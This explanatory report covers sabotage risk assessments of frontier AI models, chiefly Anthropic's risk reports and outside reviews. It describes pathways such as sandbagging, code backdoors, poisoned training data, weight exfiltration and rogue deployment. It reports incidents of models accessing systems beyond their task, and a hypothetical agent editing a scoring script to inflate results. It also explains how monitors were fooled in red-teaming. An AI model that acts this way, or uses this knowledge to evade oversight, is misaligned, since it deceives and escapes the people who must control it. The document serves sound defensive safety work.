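# Sabotage risk assessments for frontier AI models: checking current security and oversight before making a safety claim

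## What a sabotage risk assessment is

A sabotage risk assessment is a study of whether an AI model, acting on its own, could undermine its developer or another powerful organisation in a way that later contributes to a catastrophe. The developer normally assesses models its own staff already use, then publishes its conclusion and the supporting evidence. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a pilot assessment in October 2025 and has published several other assessments since. Other large developers publish safety rules and test results related to the same danger, though mostly in a different form.

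### Sabotage, misuse and loss of control

In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of "autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The word "autonomous" excludes misuse, where a person deliberately uses the model to do harm. Tricking a chatbot into helping with a biological weapon, for example, is misuse, and Anthropic handles it separately, largely with filters and limits on access.

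The definition includes "later" because a harmful act can look minor when it happens. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, covers the case of a model that slightly misreports research results. The errors compound, the company comes to trust an inadequate safeguard, and the model later exploits the gap. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) roughly quantifies "significantly" for the cases the company prioritizes, as sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least half. For example, sabotage that raised the chance from 2% to 3% would qualify.

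Many kinds of bad model behaviour don't count as sabotage. Misalignment, which means a model acting against what its developer intended, also includes flattering users (sycophancy) and writing code that just prints the answers a test expects. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) leaves out both. It uses "sabotage" for behaviours that become a distinct danger as models grow more capable, and that a developer would struggle to respond to without preparing first.

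Sabotage risk is broader than loss of control, the outcome in which people can no longer restrain an AI system. Anthropic expects any loss of control to happen through sabotage, but its concept of sabotage risk also covers sabotage that leads to other kinds of catastrophe.

Whether honest mistakes count as sabotage is less settled. In February 2026, Anthropic counted innocent errors in high-stakes work as a possible source of sabotage. Two months later, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on the model Claude Mythos Preview dropped "honest mistakes" and kept only actions that break Anthropic's published principles for Claude or are plainly undesirable. Extra risk still counts if it is an unintended side effect of a misaligned action. The February definition therefore covers an accidental hole in security code, but the April one doesn't, and anyone comparing the two documents' conclusions has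 to account for that difference.

### What models do inside a developer

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, issuing commands on a computer, reading the results and choosing the next step, sometimes for hours. AI developers use their own agents heavily. Anthropic's staff had Opus 4.6 before any customer did, and used it for research, model training, security and product safeguards, both with and without a person directing it. By August 2026, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into Anthropic's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

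Anthropic also used its previous model, Opus 4.5, to support its claim that training had not pushed Opus 4.6 towards seeking power. Opus 4.5 read the code for each of Opus 4.6's training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards) and scored it from 0 to 100 for how far it might encourage power-seeking or very broad ambitions. No environment scored above 18, apart from a small minority where the grader failed to run. This is useful evidence, but it means that part of the case for Opus 4.6 depends on Opus 4.5 having graded honestly.

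Access inside a developer matters more than access elsewhere, mainly because a model used extensively there has the opportunity to interfere with how its successors are trained and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) singles out models used extensively within major AI companies for this reason.

The likelihood of catastrophic sabotage depends a lot on how people use the models. At one extreme, Anthropic considers it very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people review and rework everything they produce. At the other, Anthropic's February reports call it "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out large pieces of technical work with little oversight, as a senior engineer would. Practice has moved towards the second case. Anthropic reported in April that Mythos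 Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but did have the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions under study. The company could not rule out any of these actions based only on the model's limited access.

Small versions of the problem have already occurred. OpenAI has described incidents with a model it was running internally. In one, a computing resource disappeared, and the model began logging into other live machines belonging to the same employee. It also tried to log into colleagues' machines, without good reason, but failed. OpenAI judged this low in severity, which seems right, but it shows that an agent with ordinary working access can act well outside its task.

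### What the developer checks

For a model to cause harm it has to attempt a harmful action, and the attempt has to succeed. Anthropic built its April 2026 update on that observation, and it can be put as a product:

chance of harm = chance of an attempt × chance that an attempt succeeds

Anthropic does not fill in numbers. The formula is still handy for sorting the evidence.

Evidence about the first factor concerns the model's propensities, or what it tends to do. Developers put the model in simulated situations where it could misbehave, read records of its real work, and look at how its predecessors behaved. Evidence about the second factor starts with what the model can do, above all whether it can carry out a complicated plan without being detected. SHADE-Arena, one test the pilot used, gives a model an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without being caught.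 Claude Opus 4 did badly, and could not avoid mentioning the side task when its visible reasoning was switched on.

The rest of the second factor is about the developer's own defences, and there are three things to look at:

- Security controls limit what a model can do in the first place. Examples are access permissions, a sandbox (a closed computing environment meant to keep the model from affecting anything outside it), and a rule that a second person must approve a code change.
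- Monitoring means reading the model's transcripts, the records of its sessions, and flagging the suspicious ones. The monitor is usually another AI model.
- The response path runs from an alert to a person who reviews it and has the authority to stop the harm.

The three only partly compensate for one another. Much of Anthropic's monitoring is asynchronous, meaning the monitor reads a transcript after the model has acted. That can be enough for a bad code change that someone can revert the next morning, but it does nothing against irreversible harm, which requires a control that blocks the action beforehand. A monitor adds very little in either case if nobody reads its alerts.

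The two factors in the formula are also not fully independent. Anthropic reasonably uses its tests of covert ability to assess both. A model that is good at hiding its intentions could behave well in the tests of its tendencies and also get past the monitor, so the same skill would weaken both halves of the argument.

It has become harder to argue that models are too limited to carry out sabotage. In the pilot, Anthropic could point out that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work. By February 2026, it described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at tasks that take a human specialist hours. In April, its description of Mythos Preview extended this to "hours or days". As the argument from limited capabilities weakens, developers need to know more about their models' tendencies and their own defences.

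### The published assessments

Anthropic has retitled its documents several times, gradually dropping the word "sabotage" from the titles, but the documents cover substantially the same risk.

- 28 October 2025: the pilot, on Claude Opus 4. It was a practice run for a future obligation, since Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which Anthropic's policy would have demanded such a document. The evidence mostly stops at 20 August 2025. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were already out by publication, and the pilot does not cover them. An internal team and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, each wrote a review.
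- 10 February 2026: the report on Opus 4.6. Anthropic had promised one for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid having to make a subjective call each time about whether a model had crossed the threshold. The date comes from the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model (a system card is the document a developer publishes with a release, mainly on test results). METR (2026) dates the version it first reviewed to 11 February, and it also reviewed a revision of 3 March.
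- February 2026: the first company-wide Risk Report. This one covers all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff can use. Sabotage is one of four risks in it, next to automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons risk. Much of the sabotage section matches the Opus 4.6 report word for word.
- 7 April 2026: the update on Mythos Preview. Anthropic admitted here to errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It also corrected the text three days later. One of the corrections made clear that an adversarial test had covered one key component of a monitoring system and not the whole of it.
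- 14 August 2026: Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August, where the section on this risk has the title "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and consists of eight claims with supporting arguments. It describes the situation up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes, and includes an internal model known only as Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release. The company's rating of the risk went from "very low" in February to "low".

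Outside reviews of the August report came out in the autumn. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was published on 20 October. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November, after a study with much more access to private data.

Anthropic's policy calls for a new Risk Report every three to six months, so the next is due between mid-November 2026 and mid-February 2027. Between reports, the company must publish a separate analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly more risk of this kind than any model it has publicly analysed.

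### What other developers publish

When the pilot came out, Bowman and colleagues knew of no comparable document from another frontier developer. Other developers mostly publish frameworks, which set out what a company will do once a model reaches some level of capability. Even a strict framework can leave readers with no idea how much the company's monitoring covers today.

OpenAI has two frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends the safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance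 Framework* is a companion tied more closely to legal requirements such as the European Union's AI Act, and may define catastrophic risk differently. The rules may soon change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes emergency safeguards that a later Preparedness Framework might make permanent.

OpenAI's account of its internal model comes closer to a sabotage assessment. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi quotes staff who say the company took down a popular unreleased system for further testing, which slowed its own work somewhat. OpenAI then replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system added. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. This is evidence about a monitor in real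 use, which no framework contains. But the replay covered kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI had already found, so it is a weak guide to how well the monitor would catch new kinds.

The other three large American developers had frameworks by the end of 2025. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company reviews a safety case before large internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. This commits it to something like a sabotage assessment, though not necessarily to publishing it. Meta's February 2025 framework dealt with cyberattacks and with chemical and biological weapons, so it did not cover a model that sabotaged Meta itself. xAI's August 2025 framework had a heading for loss of control, but the main measure under it was a benchmark of how often a model lies under pressure. Companies revise these documents often, so the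 2025 texts may not describe current practice.

### Why Anthropic calls it a risk report

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. "Safe enough" implies a standard, set beforehand, that the argument has to meet. Anthropic's policy in 2025 similarly called for an "affirmative case" for future, more capable models, showing that the company had reduced the risks "to acceptable levels".

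Bowman and colleagues deliberately avoided both terms because they were describing the level of risk they believed existed, not arguing that Anthropic had reached a level fixed in advance. Comparing the risk with a numerical threshold would have been hard, because they did not think they understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on a probability.

The modest name is accurate, but a risk report has no set target to miss, so it can't fail the way a safety case can. Its conclusion that the risk is "very low" or "low" can still be wrong, and outsiders can disagree with it. The current policy partly makes up for this. Anthropic must state the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether its models have crossed the policy's thresholds, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. The chief executive and a designated officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate.

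The same policy does come close to setting a standard in its recommendations for the whole industry. Under these, a developer whose models have this kind of access should make "a strong argument" that the models will not carry out sabotage that substantially and irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe. Anthropic expects to keep meeting that standard but says it can't guarantee it, partly because models may get better at detecting and manipulating the tests.

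## Why the assessment starts from systems already in use

Before the pilot, Anthropic's researchers had spent more than two years on safety cases for misalignment, including a couple of exercises in which they wrote a detailed case for a future model. Samuel Bowman, the pilot's first author, compared those exercises with the pilot in his talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (2025). Because the pilot dealt with a real deployment, the team had to find out exactly which security infrastructure the company had, and Bowman said this changed their focus "quite dramatically". It also exposed constraints that they had missed in the more speculative work.

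This is one participant's judgement about one company. The pilot also took six months and involved conversations with hundreds of people, which may explain part of the difference. But Bowman is probably right, because a hypothetical developer has no file permissions, on-call staff or half-finished monitoring system for anyone to find faults in.

### The earlier exercises

People had good reasons for writing these arguments early. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI) argued in 2024 that work on sketches of safety cases should start "significantly ahead" of when anyone could write a full one. Listing the evidence a future case would need shows where research is missing, and AISI expected many of the lessons to carry over even if the safeguards changed. It also warned that the 2024 sketches would not be high-confidence.

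*Safety Cases* (March 2024) sorted the possible safety arguments into four categories. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe (inability), that other measures would stop it from causing one (control), that it would behave well even if it could do harm (trustworthiness), or that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference).

Later in 2024, Roger Grosse published three sketches of safety case components on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They were for models at "ASL-4", a capability level that Anthropic's models had not reached. One sketch relied on inspecting the model's internal workings, one on control measures, and one on the incentives that training creates. Grosse wrote that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk" (quoted in *Anthropic three sketches of ASL-4 safety case components*, a 2024 forum post).

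The control sketch is a good example of what a hypothetical case can leave open. It describes a test in simulated situations, which come from a "Simulation Procedure S" whose output the model can't tell apart from real use. The name is a placeholder. Grosse acknowledged that generating realistic situations automatically was a challenging research problem, and commenters on the forum post disagreed about whether the test even required them:

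- One pointed out that a real user might ask a model to proofread an unpublished graduate textbook on number theory, which would be very expensive to fake.
- Another argued that the situations can look fake, provided they are at least as easy to attack in as the real ones and a team of people pushes the model to produce its best attacks.
- A third replied that realism guards against a model that recognises the test and deliberately attacks badly, making the defences look better than they are.

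This discussion is useful for designing a test, but Anthropic couldn't use it to find out whether anyone would have noticed an attack that week. Another commenter welcomed the sketches but wanted developers to publish and regularly update "actual instead of just hypothetical" safety cases.

### The three-part argument and why it fell short

Anthropic first intended to argue three things about Opus 4 separately: that it can't carry out catastrophic sabotage, that it isn't inclined to, and that people would notice and intervene if it tried. Each argument would back up the others. If each had a one in ten chance of being wrong, and the errors were independent, all three would be wrong only one time in a thousand. An essay Anthropic published in 2025 recommends a similar approach, called "putting up bumpers", which uses many largely independent lines of defence to catch a misaligned model.

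Bowman concluded that the plan was "not that workable" with current models.

The argument that the model was incapable of sabotage failed because some sabotage is simple. Opus 4 was bad at long, complicated work, but posting internal documents on the open internet takes little skill. Anthropic noted in the pilot that most of its technical employees could collect a lot of sensitive information without being blocked, and so could agents with similar access. Bowman said that if nobody is monitoring models or trying to stop them, they can "do a lot of quite scary things".

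The argument about motives came closest to working. Bowman was fairly convinced that the models had no hidden malign intentions. But Anthropic couldn't rule out a rare failure in which an unusual context makes a model act out of character for one session and do damage during it.

In tests reported in the pilot, Anthropic saw Opus 4 try to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only in unusual contexts, where many turns of conversation had persuaded the model that this was the ethical choice. But in simulations where Opus 4 was already running on an outside server with altered instructions, it was very likely to pursue whatever goals those instructions set. It also seemed unlikely to report that it had escaped. A single session in which the model stole its weights could therefore lead to harm that later copies would continue.

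Anthropic knew what it would need to argue convincingly that it could stop a sabotage attempt, but Bowman thought neither it nor any other frontier developer had all the infrastructure. Privacy, engineering effort and speed of response were hard to balance. Anthropic's automated monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, was still at the pilot stage. Experimental agents often had more access and less monitoring than Claude Code.

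The pilot's ratings support the same conclusion. Anthropic considered nine pathways, meaning specific routes from a harmful act by a model to a catastrophe. For each, it rated separately how much reassurance it got from the model's lack of motive and from monitoring and related safeguards. Lack of motive was a strong factor for three pathways and monitoring for only one. No pathway was rated strong on both.

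The arguments were also less independent than the plan assumed. Anthropic's trust in both its tests of motives and its monitoring relied on Opus 4 being bad at deception, so the one-in-a-thousand calculation wouldn't apply to a model that was good at hiding its reasoning.

### Many small claims, combined by pathway

Anthropic ended up defending a few dozen small claims, then wrote a couple of pages on each pathway to explain how the relevant claims combine.

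In one pathway, Opus 4 copies its weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there. Anthropic already had strict limits on how much data could leave its data centres and a rule that sensitive access required a second person. It also expected Opus 4 to make visible mistakes during such a complicated operation and to struggle to pay for computing power afterwards. This is the only pathway where Anthropic rated detection as strong.

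Very little of that helps with sandbagging, where a model deliberately does poor work on safety research. Limits on outgoing data are irrelevant, and monitoring is weak because a model can do mediocre work without writing down a plan to. Anthropic instead relied mainly on the claims that Opus 4 had shown no consistent goal that would make it sandbag across many separate sessions, and that people still took part in all the critical research. Given that involvement, Anthropic thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to more than triple the time needed for a particular experiment or safeguard.

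The result is messier than three big arguments and harder to check as a whole. Readers have to judge dozens of claims and the authors' opinion of how much each one contributes, which the pilot expresses only as "weak", "moderate" or "strong". But it's much easier to see what a particular fault would undermine.

Bowman's best example is a file-permissions problem. Nobody at Anthropic had been tracking it, but it was "load bearing" in two or three pathways, meaning that the argument for low risk depended on it. Bowman gave no technical details, so outsiders can't judge how serious it was. Ordinary security auditors might have found it, but they probably wouldn't have known that several arguments about sabotage depended on it. That dependence is the reason to fix it before other faults of the same size.

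### The list of fixes

The pilot also produced a list of ten projects that would reduce the risk or improve the evidence. Anthropic gave figures for two of them.

The larger estimate was for automatic monitoring across most internal use. Anthropic thought a simple monitor would probably catch most of the failures it was considering, even if the monitor ran on a much weaker model than Opus 4. If the monitor could also stop the model or make it try again in rare cases, Anthropic estimated that the risk could fall by more than a factor of ten. The smaller estimate was that the risk could fall by as much as half if staff added monitoring to experimental agents, which would take only trivial code changes.

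These estimates are judgements, and Anthropic showed no calculation for them. Experimental agents are part of internal use, so the gains overlap and it would be wrong to multiply them into a twentyfold reduction. The estimates are still useful for setting priorities.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), a post from 31 August, makes it possible to check progress on several of the projects:

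| Fix on the pilot's list | Estimated benefit | State at the end of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitoring of most internal use, with the power to intervene | More than tenfold lower risk | After-the-fact monitoring extends to most internal use of frontier agents. Real-time blocking is in place for some tests and training environments, and the most autonomous agents have sandboxes or classifiers |
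| Add-on monitoring for experimental agents | Up to half the risk | Anthropic is still building controls to stop staff accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |
| Automated review of code changes across the codebase | "Significantly" lower risk | An automated reviewer checks infrastructure code before it merges |

So Anthropic has made much of the most valuable fix, but it added the blocking part late, about ten months after the pilot came out, and for a different reason. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, in an outside organisation's test environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic then built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action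 before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

A developer can correctly identify a gap and still take a long time to close it, as also happened with experimental agents. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources among the problems Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report.

### Objections to starting from an inventory

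An inventory goes out of date because developers keep changing their models and infrastructure. The August 2026 report, for example, doesn't cover Opus 5, which Anthropic released after the report's cutoff date.

The assessment can be repeated, as Anthropic's policy now requires. Repeats should take less work, because the first round produces a list of questions and of people who can answer them. Stating the dates clearly also helps. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers the agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives an assessment window of exactly four weeks.

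Waiting until a model is in use also provides evidence that isn't available for a hypothetical model. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR found several subclaims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

**An inventory alone doesn't show which gaps matter.** This objection is correct, as the pilot illustrates. Of the pathways it covered, Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks of confidential information, so someone working only from a list of weak safeguards would probably start there. But Anthropic also thought leaks were the pathway furthest removed from catastrophe, and had dropped them from its list by February 2026.

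Bowman's account is consistent with the objection. The team began by laying out the pathways, which Bowman said was really important for making the argument manageable. The file-permissions problem stood out only because the team knew which arguments depended on it. Bowman and colleagues reported that drafting the pilot and working with its reviewers in turn led them to "substantially revise" their threat models, their accounts of how harm could come about.

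**Safeguards that are good enough today may fail against stronger models.** In the pilot, Anthropic said it expected that models in the relatively near future might be able to deliberately subvert many of its tests and safeguards, which could require a substantial redesign.

Today's safeguards can be tested against an attacker who is better than today's models. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. If the monitors had also been reading the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that the same attacks would be very hard for current models. The monitors would offer much less protection against a model that could plan without leaving a readable trace, so that ability is something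 to watch for.

Developers can limit their exposure in the meantime. Anthropic first deployed Model 2, its unreleased internal model, in a limited way and in places with better controls.

None of this fully answers thezvi's worry that a model clever enough to see that sabotage would probably fail may not attempt it until its chances improve. Attempts could then begin suddenly after a long period of good behaviour, with no warning in the developer's records. No one has observed this, but the argument from incentives is plausible, since people often behave this way when being caught would hurt them. To prepare for it, developers have to reason about models that don't exist yet.

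The choice of pathways is speculative. In the pilot, Anthropic avoided claiming that its nine pathways covered everything, and claimed only that the same evidence would also count strongly against any other severe pathway. The August 2026 report goes further, and one of its main claims is that the threat modelling is sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), a sympathetic explanation of the report, finds the support for this claim unsatisfying because it is essentially that Anthropic tried hard to think of pathways.

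thezvi has a sharper version of the complaint. Anthropic built its defences with these eight pathways in mind, so good results on them are weak evidence about a ninth, much as a student's marks on questions seen in advance are weak evidence about new ones.

Events in 2026 support the critics. Anthropic admitted that its hardening work that year had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". According to a letter from US Representative Greg Casar's office, based on Anthropic's account, the earliest of the three hacking incidents happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic started reviewing its evaluation transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The August rating also changed for reasons outside the pathway analysis. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because of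 recent cybersecurity incidents.

Many controls work whatever the model is trying to do. In 2026 Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which hinders leaks, theft of model weights, and plans that nobody has thought of. thezvi suggests that monitoring should likewise randomly sample every kind of activity and flag anything the monitor can't explain.

Besides listing the plots it can imagine, a developer can list the places where its models run with access to tools. This second list is finite, and staff can check it against computing records and contracts. If Anthropic's list had included tests run by outside organisations, someone would at least have had to ask who was monitoring them. The July incidents are therefore evidence of a flaw in Anthropic's inventory as much as in its threat analysis.

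Developers need threat analysis to choose which acts to worry about, rank the gaps they find, and anticipate changes that a model's record wouldn't reveal. But threat analysis can't establish whether a current model would get away with any of those acts. That requires finding out what the permissions are, what the monitors cover, and who gets the alerts. Bowman's team spent most of its last several months gathering this sort of information, and less time arguing about threat models. That seems roughly the right balance for a developer assessing models it already runs, provided it stays willing to revise its list of pathways.

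## Choosing the models, uses and harmful acts to check

Before anyone can check permissions or monitors, a developer has to decide which models and uses to assess and what date the evidence describes. It then needs a list of harmful acts to trace through its systems.

### One model or the whole company

Assessing a single model is simpler because all the test results concern the same system. Anthropic did this for Opus 4 and Opus 4.6. But developers replace their models every few months, so each assessment takes a lot of work and is soon out of date.

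In the pilot, Anthropic tried to get around the problem by listing its load-bearing claims, with events that would put each of them in doubt. Some of the events are precise enough to check:

- A later model fails less than half as often as Opus 4 on one of the tests of sabotage ability, and the improvement looks genuine.
- Anthropic gives a new model at least five times as many rounds of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as the previous one.
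- Staff use a new model where one of the pathways applies, and fewer than 25 technical employees have any meaningful view of what it does there.

Anthropic checked Opus 4.1 against the list and concluded that the pilot covered it. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 didn't qualify, partly because both showed more evaluation awareness, meaning they more often recognised when they might be in a test.

A company-wide assessment suits the practical questions better. The code reviewers, file permissions and on-call staff are mostly the same for every model, so there is little reason to interview everyone again for each release. However, differences between models get less attention. In August 2026, Anthropic focused on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and covered its other models briefly in a separate section.

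### Models that only staff can use

Limiting Anthropic's August assessment to released models would have left out Model 2, which has some of the best opportunities for sabotage. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff use the model heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. A model used this way could plant a security hole in the code or corrupt the data used to train its successor.

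Model 2 is also better at this work than Mythos 5. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on 449 real research and development problems from inside the company.

Less outside evidence exists about an unreleased model. Model 2 has no record of public use like the one that reassured METR about Opus 4.6, so its assessment has to rely more on Anthropic's own transcripts, monitors and staff reports.

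A safety review before public launch would also come too late for an internal model, and Model 2 would never get one. The August report therefore has a section on Anthropic's review before internal deployment. In the pilot, Anthropic already relied on an alignment audit (a broad set of tests for hidden goals and harmful tendencies) run before wide use inside or outside the company. It accepted small-scale use before the audit, provided that people closely supervised any model actions that could have real-world effects.

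This exception is reasonable, since staff learn a lot about a model by working with it, but "small-scale" is easy to interpret too broadly. A simple check is to look at the usage logs for the weeks before the reviewers signed off.

### The date of the evidence

After the pilot's August 2025 cutoff, Anthropic kept editing the report in response to its reviewers, but to clarify how things stood at that date, not to add new safeguards. Without this limit, a developer could quietly fix whatever the reviewers found and publish a description of the fixed system.

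A report with a cutoff date is already old when it comes out. The pilot appeared 69 days after its cutoff, and the August 2026 report 30 days after. thezvi thought that even a month was quite a while at the current pace of development. Staff should also date each answer they collect, because someone may have switched off a monitor since its owner described it.

### Where the models work

Anthropic focused on internal use in the pilot, partly because models have access to large amounts of computing power there. Claude Code was the most widely used internal tool that let a model take consequential actions directly, but Claude also reviewed code, produced training data and ran inside experimental agents. An assessment that covered only Claude Code would have missed these other uses.

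Anthropic thought governments accounted for most of the remaining risk from uses outside the company, well ahead of other AI developers. External uses are harder to check because customers can connect Claude to any system without telling Anthropic. The pilot's argument therefore depended on assumptions about customers, which have to be rechecked over time. One was that no major government relied on Claude so heavily that Claude could sway high-stakes decisions.

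### From nine pathways to eight

None of the pilot's pathways is itself a catastrophe. Each ends in an intermediate outcome that could make one more likely, which is useful for an inventory. Staff can work out who would notice a stolen file, but "who would notice a loss of control?" is too vague to investigate. These were the nine:

1. Diffuse sandbagging: the model does slightly poor work across a large amount of safety research.
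2. Targeted sabotage of safety research: the model plants a costly bug or tampers with a few well-chosen experiments.
3. Code backdoors: the model leaves security holes that later models can find more easily than people can.
4. Poisoned training data: the model writes or edits data so that its successor will pursue a particular goal in certain circumstances.
5. Leaks: the model damages its developer by putting confidential information on the open internet.
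6. Escape, or "self-exfiltration": the model copies its weights to an outside server and keeps itself running there.
7. Rogue internal deployment: the model starts an unmonitored copy of itself on the developer's own computers and keeps it running.
8. Sabotage at other AI developers: the model does similar things while working for another company that can train frontier models.
9. Sabotage of government decisions: the model shapes what officials read and hear in order to influence important decisions.

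The August 2026 list has eight pathways: diffuse sandbagging, targeted undermining of safety research, code backdoors, poisoned training data, escape, rogue internal deployment, undermining research at other developers, and undermining government decisions. Leaks have been off the list since February, and "undermining" has replaced "sabotage". The numbering has also changed, so pathway 6 is escape in the pilot but rogue internal deployment in August.

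Leaks fit awkwardly on the list because they raise the risk of catastrophe only if Anthropic's work lowers that risk on balance, which the pilot states as an assumption. Anyone who doubts this assumption has little reason to include leaks. But a developer that drops them should still check what its agents can send to the internet, because a model would also need outbound access to escape.

Anthropic also estimated how many times the model would have to misbehave on each pathway and how difficult the hardest step would be. Diffuse sandbagging would take many easy acts, a leak would take one or two easy acts, and an escape would begin with a few very difficult ones.

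These estimates affect what the defences have to achieve. Anthropic expected that a few clear sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw the model from important work or watch it much more closely. A monitor that misses most attempts can therefore stop a plan that needs hundreds of them, but it's a poor defence against a single leak.

The table matches each pathway to the defences Anthropic described in the pilot. Those were its defences in summer 2025, and another developer would have to list its own.

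| Pathway (pilot numbering) | Controls | Monitors | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Diffuse sandbagging | None that would block it | After-the-fact monitor on Claude Code | Researchers who take part in the work and review it |
| 2. Targeted sabotage of safety research | Code review, for some research code | Claude Code monitor; automated code reviewer | The researcher running the experiment; code reviewers |
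| 3. Code backdoors | Required code review; limits on network traffic | Automated code reviewer on part of the codebase; Claude Code monitor | Code reviewers; security team |
| 4. Poisoned training data | Automatic filters on much of the data, but not all | Later audits of the successor model | Staff who spot-check the data |
| 5. Leaks | User approval for new commands; limits on access to files | Few that would act in time | The user in the session; leak investigators |
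| 6. Escape | Limits on outgoing data; two-person approval for access to weights | Monitors for theft of weights | Security specialists who can step in during an attempt |
| 7. Rogue internal deployment | Permissions on the computing clusters | Security tools on servers | The user whose account the model used; staff who notice missing computing power |
| 8. Other AI developers | Anthropic's terms of service; the other company's controls | Very little that Anthropic can see | The other company's staff |
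| 9. Government decisions | Restricted use by governments | Very little that Anthropic can see | Officials and their advisers |

The Claude Code monitor comes up in several rows, so a fault in it would weaken several arguments at once.

### The walk-through

The table lists who should stop each act. To find out whether they would, Bowman and the pilot team took one odd behaviour at a time and asked who would see it, whom they would tell, whether anyone would get paged, what would happen automatically, and how quickly people would respond.

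An interview only establishes what someone believes. Each answer also needs a record:

| Question | Record that would prove the answer |
|---|---|
| Who or what would see it? | A recent session from the same tool, present in the monitor's log with a score |
| Whom would they tell? | An earlier report of strange behaviour, with the name of the person who took it on |
| Is anyone paged? | The on-call rota and a past page that someone acknowledged |
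| What happens automatically? | The current settings and a log entry in which the system blocked an action or ended a session |
| How long does each step take? | Times for the act, the alert, the first human reading and the intervention |

Sometimes no record exists because nothing like the harmful act has ever happened. Staff can then stage a harmless version of it and measure the response, as a later section describes.

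### An altered safety experiment

Suppose a researcher is testing a new monitor, and the company will use the result to decide whether to give agents wider permissions. The researcher asks an agent to run 500 trials and add up the results. The monitor catches 300 of the 500 harmful actions, or 60%, but the agent edits the scoring script so that 150 misses count as catches, and reports 90%.

At Anthropic in summer 2025, who or what would have seen the agent's edit depended on the tool. If the agent ran in Claude Code, the researcher might have noticed the edit while approving commands. The automatic monitor read a large majority of internal Claude Code sessions and would have had a good chance of catching an agent that wrote down what it was doing. An experimental agent might have had no monitor.

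Code review would probably have missed the edit, because the automated reviewer mainly checked infrastructure code and researchers merged their own code into the main codebase less consistently. No reviewer would see a scoring script that stayed in the researcher's folder. The records to ask for are the monitor's entry for a comparable session and the script's change history.

A researcher who found the edit would probably post it in Anthropic's internal feedback channel. Staff would then decide how much effort to put into investigating it. In the pilot, Anthropic said it was less likely to investigate failures that are rarer and have no clear path to catastrophe.

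That's sensible for ordinary bugs, but targeted sabotage is rare by design, and one wrong scoring script looks much like an ordinary bug. Someone therefore has to be responsible for asking whether the error was deliberate. A past report of a similar error, and the response to it, would show whether anyone asks.

**Is anyone paged?** If no one will use a result for a week, an alert about it can wait until the next working day, but a named person should have to read it then. If the monitor posts to a channel that no one is required to read, the answer is no, regardless of the channel's description.

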